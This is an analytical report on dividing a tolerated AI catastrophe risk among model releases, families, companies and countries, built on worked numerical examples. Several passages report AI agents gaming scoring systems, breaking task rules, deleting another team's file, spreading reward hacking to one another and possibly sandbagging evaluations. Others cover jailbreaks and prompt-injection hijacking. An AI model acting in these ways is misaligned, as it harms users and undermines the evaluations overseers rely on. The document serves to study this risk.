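Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a company would release about 30 models a year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator divides a total risk of 1,000 per million per year among five companies, which have ten model families and 20 releases in use. Over the next year, each company releases 30 models and starts one new family. A sixth company enters with one model, and nobody withdraws anything. The table shows how much risk the regulator would then permit if every new unit (company, family or release) received the same share as the old ones.

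| Unit of account | Number at the start | Share of each (per million) | Number a year later | Permitted total (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 50 | 171 | 8,550 |
| Family | 10 | 100 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Company | 5 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Industry | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If each release gets its own share of 50 per million, the permitted total grows by about 7,500 per million every year, without limit. The regulator could instead keep the total at 1,000 per million and divide it among all the releases in use. Each share would then fall from 50 to less than 6 per million within the year, and a company could get more of the total by releasing more models.

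The actual risk may grow much more slowly than the permitted risk. Neon scored only one point higher than an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, and cost about 17% less per task. Many people will use Neon instead of Carbon, but a rule that gives Neon its own share still lets Google add that full share of risk.

It is also unclear what counts as one release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout.

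A model's behaviour can also change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same biology questions over time. Most models changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. A model could also become more willing to answer dangerous questions without a new release to alert a regulator.

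Companies could exploit vagueness about what counts as a new model. If each release received a share of the total risk tolerance, a company could sell one model as several editions to get more shares. If each release instead triggered a costly assessment, a company could avoid it by changing a model without changing its name.

The regulator could set one risk limit for each model family, meaning all the models that a company builds from one large training run. A company would find it harder to gain extra allowance by creating new families than by releasing new models. A shared limit also suits flaws that every model in the family inherits. But the regulator would have to decide whether a small model trained on a larger one's answers belongs to the same family, and the company would argue for whichever answer allowed it more risk.

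If each company has a single share of the total, a new release uses up part of that share instead of adding another. Internal use has to count toward the share because unreleased models can do harm outside the company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the test that led to that attack, roughly 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scoring system. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

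A company could still reduce the risk attributed to it by splitting in two, as chemical plants and airlines can, or by licensing its model to a partner. The regulator could prevent companies from using licensing this way by attributing the risk from every copy of a model to its developer, whoever runs it.

If the whole industry shared a single risk account, companies would gain nothing by renaming models or splitting up. However, a company that made a risky release would keep all the profit, while the release would reduce the risk allowance left for its rivals as well as itself. Companies could also dispute who belongs to the industry, such as whether a firm that adapts another company's model counts. An industry account is useful for checking the total, but somebody still has to assign shares to companies.

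### One weak safeguard is enough

Making one AI model harder to misuse may not lower the total risk, because a person who wants help with an attack needs only one model that provides it. Chemical plants are different, because making one safer lowers the total risk whatever happens at the others.

The research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, so an attacker would have had little reason to keep trying the first two models.

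The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, shows a similar spread. In a November competition, participants got past the safeguards of the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and those of the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 6% chance of at least one success against the most resistant model and a 91% chance against the least resistant.

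Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models. Nine of the models stop 99% of would-be attackers and the tenth stops 20%. The average is 91%, but if attackers know which model has the weakest safeguards, at most 20% of them are stopped.

Separate shares therefore work badly for this kind of risk. If a company improves its safeguards and attackers move to a rival, the risk attributed to the company falls, the risk attributed to the rival rises and the total stays the same. The total falls only when the weakest safeguard improves, and only until it matches the next weakest. A minimum standard for every sufficiently capable model would work better. FAR.AI has proposed one made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

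The least protected model does not always determine the risk, because it may also be the least useful to an attacker. A skilled attacker would look for the most capable model whose safeguards they could beat, while a less skilled attacker might use whatever model they already had. Autonomy risks add up more like those of factories, because an AI system can escape control without an attacker choosing it.

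### When many models share a flaw

Developers train their models in similar ways, so several models may have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks, with rules about what the models could do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that every model tried to break the rules to reach its goal. In 475 runs each, three OpenAI models did so 11.4% to 14.1% of the time, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so 9.1% of the time. This suggests a common cause, though it does not show that the models would all misbehave at once.

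Misbehaviour can also spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Of the agents that saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

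The Dutch site formula, C = (100·β / (k·√N))², shows how much this matters for C, the height of each model's limit line. As an illustration, take 50 models, the β of 0.03 that reproduces the Dutch line for chemical plants, and a k of 3:

1. If the models fail independently, C is (3 / (3 × √50))², which is 0.02.
2. If one flaw makes all 50 fail together, N replaces √N in the formula, and C is (3 / (3 × 50))², which is 0.0004.

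Each model's share is therefore 50 times smaller when all the models fail together. Partial dependence also reduces the share. With these values of β and k, C is 1 / (N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between any two models' failures (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together).

| Relation between the 50 models' failures | C for each model |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 |
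| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 0.0034 |
| All fail together | 0.0004 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes each share almost six times smaller. The number of models also matters more when they share flaws. Going from 50 to 100 models halves C if failures are independent, but cuts it to a quarter if all the models fail together.

If the 50 models are instead alternative routes to a single attack, there is only one catastrophe to count, so the whole group is one source with a C of 1. The right limit for an individual model could therefore vary by a factor of 2,500 depending on how the models' failures are related, even if society's tolerance and the number of models stayed the same.

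### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall existing copies. The model therefore uses up part of the total in every later year.

Suppose a developer releases one open-weight model every three months, and each adds 10 per million to the yearly risk. After five years there are 20 such models. If their risk does not decline, together they use 200 per million of the total every year, even if the developer closes. A developer that released models at the same pace but withdrew each after a year would use at most 40 per million.

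An old model may add less risk each year as defences improve and attackers switch to newer models. It may also become more dangerous if people find better tools to use with it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A regulator could account for this by deducting the model's expected lifetime risk from the developer's risk allowance at release. If a model's annual risk starts at 10 per million and halves every year, the deduction is 20 per million. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the deduction is 100 per million, and if it never falls, the total grows without limit.

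If each company had its own share of the tolerated risk, an open-weight release would use up much more of that share than offering the same model through a service that the company can switch off. Some people would object that open models let independent researchers study AI and let small firms use it cheaply. Those benefits could justify a larger share, but the lasting risk would still count against it.

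### Should every model or company get the same share?

Gray Swan's tests of how often AI agents cheat give an idea of how much models can differ. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Cheating could mean tampering with the scoring or finishing a task by doing something the user would not want. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

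| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Individual figures are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but that uncertainty is small compared with that gap. If catastrophic risks differed as much, equal shares would give some companies a larger risk allowance than they needed and require others to reduce their risk drastically. Equal shares could still be the simplest rule, but a regulator would need to defend them for their simplicity and could not assume that the models were alike.

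Models from the same company can also differ widely in how often they cheat, which a company average doesn't show. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. Even within the Gemini 4 family, the worst model cheated more than twice as often as the best.

Cheating rates do not measure catastrophic risk, so a regulator could not use them to set the shares. A weak model that often cheats may be unable to do much damage, while a highly capable one could cause a disaster on a rare occasion when it cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but it also has OpenAI's highest rating for cyber capability.

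The ranking of models changes with the danger being tested. Gray Swan also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking material so that an agent will follow them. Two Gemini 4 models did best on this test. Over 15 attacks, attackers had a 2.3% chance of hijacking Gemini 4 Argon and a 94.3% chance of hijacking Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). The size of the allowance a company deserves might therefore depend on which test is used.

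### Newcomers and foreign developers

Once a regulator has allocated the whole total, a new company has no share. The regulator could keep a reserve for newcomers, let them buy permits from existing companies, or make all shares expire after a few years and divide the total again. If five companies each had a share of 200 per million and a sixth received an equal share, each share would fall to about 167 per million. The first five would have to cut their risk by a sixth even though their own products had not changed.

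Existing companies would therefore have a reason to oppose new licences, and a regulator that listened to them could protect them from competition in the name of safety. Exempting small developers, most of which are unlikely to build the most dangerous models, would make entry easier. But if a hundred exempt developers each added a risk of 1 per million, together they would use a tenth of a total of 1,000 per million.

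A foreign developer uses part of the total without needing permission. If foreign companies impose a risk of 400 per million and society tolerates 1,000, the government has 600 to divide at home. If the foreign risk rises to 1,000, nothing remains. Even if the government then closed every domestic developer, the total would still be at its limit, and the country would lose the benefits of its own AI industry. Banning foreign models from the domestic market would help only a little, because an attacker could use them abroad.

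A government could set a limit for domestic companies alone. This would be easier to enforce, but people would still face risk from foreign developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a similar question about the speed of AI development and suggests that starting with US regulation may make sense, although the group's preferred plan begins with international coordination.

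How far domestic limits can go depends partly on the lead over foreign rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, though he wants coordination with China on safety.

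### When one developer holds back

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and higher alignment standards. No security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

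The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Because Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, the estimate does not isolate how much rivals would catch up. It also excludes any benefit from better security or alignment.

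Which activities a company stops may matter more than how long it waits. Anthropic also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland's group projects that keeping this practice throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay it by about two months. All these estimates come from the same uncertain model.

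A company that holds back may also lose customers to its rivals, and some of the risk will go with them. If a developer cuts its own risk by 100 per million, the fall in the total is

100 × (1 − fraction of the use that moves × relative risk of the rival)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company stops serving a use that accounts for 100 units of risk. If half of that use moves to an equally risky rival, total risk falls by only 50. If 80% moves to a rival that is twice as risky for the same use, the total rises by 60. A regulator that looked only at the first company would record a fall of 100 in both cases. Nobody appears to have measured how much use actually moves to rivals in AI.

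The opposite effect is also possible. If rivals copy one company's safeguard, that company's caution could reduce the total risk by more than its own share. Amodei calls this spread of good practices a "Race to the Top". He writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and it is stronger evidence of interest than of lower risk.

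Giving every company a share of the total would reduce the danger that risk moves from one company to another, because a rival that gained customers would have to keep the risk from their use within its own limit. This would work only for rivals that had a limit. If customers moved to a foreign service or downloaded an open-weight model, the risk would remain but would no longer be counted.

### Who would keep the account?

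Someone would have to track how much of the total each company had used and be able to act when too little remained. Four kinds of institution could try to do this.

| Keeper | Information it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Every model in use, including internal ones; safeguards; comparable risk estimates; shared weaknesses | Foreign developers |
| International body | The same from each country, plus proof that governments and companies are reporting honestly | States that refuse to join or to allow inspection |
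| Insurers | Which customers depend on which models; how much each policy could pay; which failures could cause many claims | Harm that nobody has insured |
| Industry agreement | Members' risk estimates, release plans and safeguards, in a common format | Companies that do not join, or that leave |

A licensing regulator could refuse to license a new model when the total was used up, or require the company to withdraw an old one. It would need access to companies' internal information, because outsiders cannot count models that a developer uses only internally. Amodei proposes independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check a company's entries, but someone would still have to combine the entries from different companies and look for flaws that several of them share.

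An international body could cover companies that no single regulator reaches, but countries would first have to divide the total among themselves, and they would need a way to detect cheating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a joint slowdown, and said the leading companies would have to take part and offer credible proof that they had slowed. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check AI risk they would need access to computer centres, training records and the models themselves, which governments and companies have strong reasons to keep secret. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would be useful but would carry only a small part of this information.

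Insurers already keep a private version of such an account. They limit their accumulated exposure, which is the amount they would have to pay if one event led to claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 2,000 policies, each covering up to $5 million in losses from AI failures. If 1% of the customers make a full claim in a normal year, the insurer pays $100 million. But it would owe $10 billion if all the customers used the same model and that model failed for everyone. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out which customers depend on the same model, and to charge more or refuse cover when too many do.

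This incentive weakens for the worst catastrophes. An insurer cannot pay more than it has, so it gains little by distinguishing an event that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse. It can exclude such events from its policies, but this protects only the insurer, not the public. An insurer also cannot stop a developer that chooses to go without insurance.

Companies could start an agreement among themselves sooner than a government could pass a law. The main obstacle, which Russell also described, is the prisoner's dilemma reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all cooperated. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the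 frontier" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

An agreement on shares would also require rivals to exchange sensitive information. A neutral auditor could collect each member's estimates in confidence and publish only the total, keeping release plans and security weaknesses from competitors. But a member that wanted a larger share could understate its risk, and one that exceeded its share could leave. An agreement on minimum safeguards would require less of members, because an auditor could test each model without first settling how much of society's risk tolerance its developer could use.

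## Can AI risk be estimated well enough for such limits to bind?

To enforce these limits, a regulator would sometimes have to refuse a model or penalise a company because its estimated risk exceeded its share. Present estimates are too rough to settle such a case when the company is near its limit, since even an estimate made in good faith may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A regulator can still use them to help choose which abilities should trigger safeguards, and to identify sets of limits that are inconsistent with the total risk society has chosen to tolerate.

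### Why sceptics distrust the numbers

The worst harms from AI have no accident record, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. A regulator would need about 3,000 catastrophe-free years under unchanged conditions to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. After five such years, it could rule out only a yearly chance above about 45%. Forecasters therefore depend on models and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable than incident data.

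Unlike metal parts, attackers also adapt, looking for a weaker defence when they meet a strong one. More people may also attempt an attack once it becomes easier. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge this link but leave it out of their cyber models. If a new AI system doubled an attack's chance of success, and this doubled the number of attempts, the risk would quadruple, but an estimate that held attempts constant would show only a doubling.

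AI models change within months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Two models released in February 2026 never completed it in ten attempts each. Of two released in April, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Allowing 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Meanwhile, Murray and colleagues report that experts may need a month of part-time work to finish one risk model.

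Even the amount of harm that existed before AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Forecasts of autonomy risk can differ by a factor of a thousand, as the domain estimates showed.

More data would not solve every problem. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI also involves "radical uncertainty", John Kay and Mervyn King's term for situations in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. A regulator can keep a reserve for unlisted risks, but in such situations it has no evidence for how large the reserve should be.

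### Is the comparison with older industries fair?

Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these problems with AI developers, researchers and officials at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* discusses the comparison under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to study, and that one system can be used for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

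The reply is partly persuasive. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from SaferAI, the first nuclear risk estimates were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods and invite criticism, and engineers came to understand much better how reactors could fail. However, a reactor runs for decades, so analysts have time to correct its risk estimate. A developer may replace an AI model before anyone has corrected the estimate for that model.

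A survey from late 2024 found a similar mixture of interest and doubt. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement.

| Statement | Mean score |
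|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Other industries' risk thresholds may not suit advanced AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on those of other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
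| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Risk thresholds should work as a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

On average, the experts wanted a high estimate to prompt questions, but they disagreed on whether it should settle the matter. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds seem desirable. Some of the 45 respondents to a separate public consultation were more doubtful. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

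### How ten reasonable estimates can give a misleading total

Uncertainty causes a problem when a regulator adds up shares. Suppose that ten sources each have a median estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, so the true risk is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The medians add up to 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that the uncertainty is lognormal, with a factor of ten per standard deviation, so each true risk has about a two-thirds chance of being between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year.

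Errors in the two directions do not cancel out. If the true risk is ten times the median, it is higher by 9 in 100,000, but if it is a tenth of the median, it is lower by only 0.9 in 100,000. The mean is therefore well above the median. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the natural logarithm of the factor, here ln 10, or about 2.3. The multiplier is e^2.65, or about 14. Expected values add whether or not the errors are related, so the expected total is about 14 in 10,000, or 1 in 700. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one source alone exceeds 1 in 10,000, the supposed total for all ten.

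| Uncertainty per standard deviation | Sum of the medians | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Factor of 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Factor of 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 in 10,000 |

The expected total is the right figure to compare with a tolerance because, for risks this small, it is the chance of catastrophe after allowing for uncertainty. Many published forecasts of AI risk are medians, so a regulator that added them up could seriously understate the total risk.

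One remedy is a safety margin, which sets the working limit below the level of risk that society will accept. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for more serious and irreversible harms. To keep the expected total at 1 in 10,000 in this example, each median could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. If better evidence narrowed the uncertainty to a factor of three, the permitted median would rise to about 1 in 180,000. Better measurement, as well as lower risk, could therefore help a company stay within its limit.

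A regulator could instead require the 95th percentile of each estimate to stay within the share. If uncertainty is a factor of ten per standard deviation, the 95th percentile is 44 times the median, which makes this rule about three times stricter than a limit on the mean. But the rule fails when uncertainty is so extreme that it exceeds a factor of about 27 per standard deviation, because a few very high possibilities then pull the mean above the 95th percentile.

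Margins of this kind don't cover dangers that the estimators left out. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and advise modelling those events separately.

### From a probability to a safeguard

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds, and even in choosing those thresholds they would treat a risk estimate as only one consideration. A company might leave a threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, and it should also follow principles of safe design, such as having backups for important safeguards.

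Campos and colleagues describe the step from risk to capability more formally. They pair a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a "key control indicator", which measures how strong the safeguards are. A company's risk tolerance and one of the indicators together determine the other. In their fictional example, a company whose model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company cannot reach that level, it must stop development until it can.

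They concede that such links are still hard to quantify. Indicators also become less useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues put the top score on Cybench at about 93%, too high for the test to distinguish the best models. A regulator that had used it would need a new test and new estimates of what each score meant.

To see where judgement enters, suppose a company receives a fifth of the cyber budget, or 50 of the 250 per million from the earlier equal division. All the figures in this example are invented.

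| Step | Result | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share | At most 50 per million a year | How much risk society accepts and how to divide it |
| Attempts | Attackers would use the model in 20 attempts a year at a catastrophic attack | How many capable groups exist and what they want |
| Effect of ability | The model adds 1 per million to each attempt's chance of success if it never completes a simulated attack, and 100 per million if it sometimes does | Whether success in a simulation predicts success against a defended network |
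| Capability threshold | The weaker model adds 20 per million a year and the stronger one 2,000, so the first completed simulation triggers safeguards | How many trials to run and how much computing to allow |
| Safeguard | Safeguards must stop 97.5% of attempts to bring 2,000 down to 50 | Whether testers try as hard as real attackers |

To show with 95% confidence that no more than 2.5% of attempts succeed, auditors would need 119 independent, realistic attempts with no successes.

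The capability threshold is much less sensitive to error than the safeguard requirement. If the figure of 100 per million were ten times too high or too low, the stronger model would add 200 or 20,000 per million a year. Both exceed the share, so the threshold could stay where it is. But the safeguards would have to stop 75% of attempts in the first case and 99.75% in the second, and proving the higher figure would take about 1,200 test attempts without a success.

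Anterola and colleagues found much the same pattern. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To keep the increase below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. Across the whole interval for the starting figure for cybercrime, the increase would range from about $14 billion to $136 billion, so it would exceed $1 billion in every case. It is much less certain whether giving access only to vetted customers would keep the increase below $1 billion. That depends on the starting figure and on how well the developer screens and monitors customers, for which the researchers used their own guesses.

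They also assumed that AI does not help defenders. If AI defences cancelled all the added harm from common fraud and malicious software, about $18 billion would remain.

Their proposed trigger applies when tests show that a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, so it does not depend on these sums. The number of trials and the computing budget are fixed in advance. The number of trials matters because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. For biological risk, the researchers found too little evidence to propose any number. Most existing tests measure what a model knows, while the later stages of an attack depend more on practical skill and materials.

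### When a limit becomes an allowance

A company may feel entitled to use up its share of a risk budget. Campos and colleagues write that developers may "spend" risk up to the tolerance. A company that adds a risk of 20 per million and has a share of 50 per million could release something more dangerous without breaking the limit, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the increase.

The ALARP duty to keep reducing risk even below the limit, as far as is reasonably practicable, would prevent this. Respondents to the thresholds survey gave a version of this rule a mean score of 0.90. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who consider the principle vague and fear that it leads to harmful caution and less innovation.

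The duty also depends on uncertain estimates, but many decisions would be the same even if the estimates were far off. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an event that would kill a million people by 10 in a million, which prevents ten expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life and a disproportion factor of ten, the company would have to adopt it at any cost up to $1 billion a year. If the estimated reduction were ten times too high, the ceiling should have been $100 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $20 million would be compulsory either way.

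Tradable permits would complicate this duty. A company that had to reduce its risk could sell the permits it no longer needed, and the buyer could then add the same amount of risk. The regulator would have to cancel those permits for total risk to fall.

### Who checks the estimates?

Companies that must stay below a limit have a reason to produce low risk estimates, and uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could reach the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". If an estimate is the product of five quantities, analysts can reduce it by two-thirds by shading each one down by 20%, without making an obviously false claim.

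Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require companies to use more varied and external assessors. Different assessors could also estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one person determines the result. Campos and colleagues want independent organisations to review the test methods and run their own tests. In the thresholds survey, having accredited third parties verify whether systems exceed thresholds scored 1.28, compared with 0.79 for having the companies do it themselves.

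Outside assessors have less reason than the company to bias the estimates, but they would repeat its mistakes if they relied on the same tests. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues point out that either problem would make the estimates too low in every risk model at once, and they expect the chance of this to matter more than any other quantity. Campos and colleagues ask testers to work at least as hard as likely attackers would, which addresses a lack of effort but may not reveal sandbagging.

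### What a rough budget can still do

A regulator can check whether its limits are consistent without measuring the risk of any model. If a government accepted a total risk of 0.5% a year, the earlier limits of 0.1% for each of 40 models would add up to eight times that total. The limits would fit within the total only if about 90% of each model's risk came from events that would otherwise happen through any of the other models. Anyone defending the limits would have to argue openly that the risks overlap that much.

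The same reasoning can reveal the tolerance behind an existing safeguard. In the cyber example, a company whose safeguards stopped only 90% of attempts would be accepting a yearly risk of 200 per million, four times its share. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that every capability threshold implicitly contains such a tolerance. It describes typical conversations in which two people disagree about whether safeguards are adequate until one of them says that a 5% chance of more than a million deaths is acceptable, which lets them debate that probability directly.

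An estimate far above a model's share of the tolerance can also justify action, even if it is uncertain. Suppose one standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of ten. The true risk then has only about a 2% chance of being within the share if the median estimate is 100 times the share, and a 16% chance if it is ten times the share. A regulator could refuse the model in the first case and demand further tests or stronger safeguards in the second. If the estimate were close to the share, the regulator would have to rely on capability tests and judgement, much as the FAA combines its figures with engineering judgement.

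Finally, people can compare numerical forecasts with what happens. One of the models from Murray and colleagues predicts that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can solve nearly all the tasks in a particular hacking benchmark. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it did not appear, the researchers would have reason to revise the estimate. But AI systems and attackers' methods both change so quickly that it would be hard to tell which assumption was wrong.
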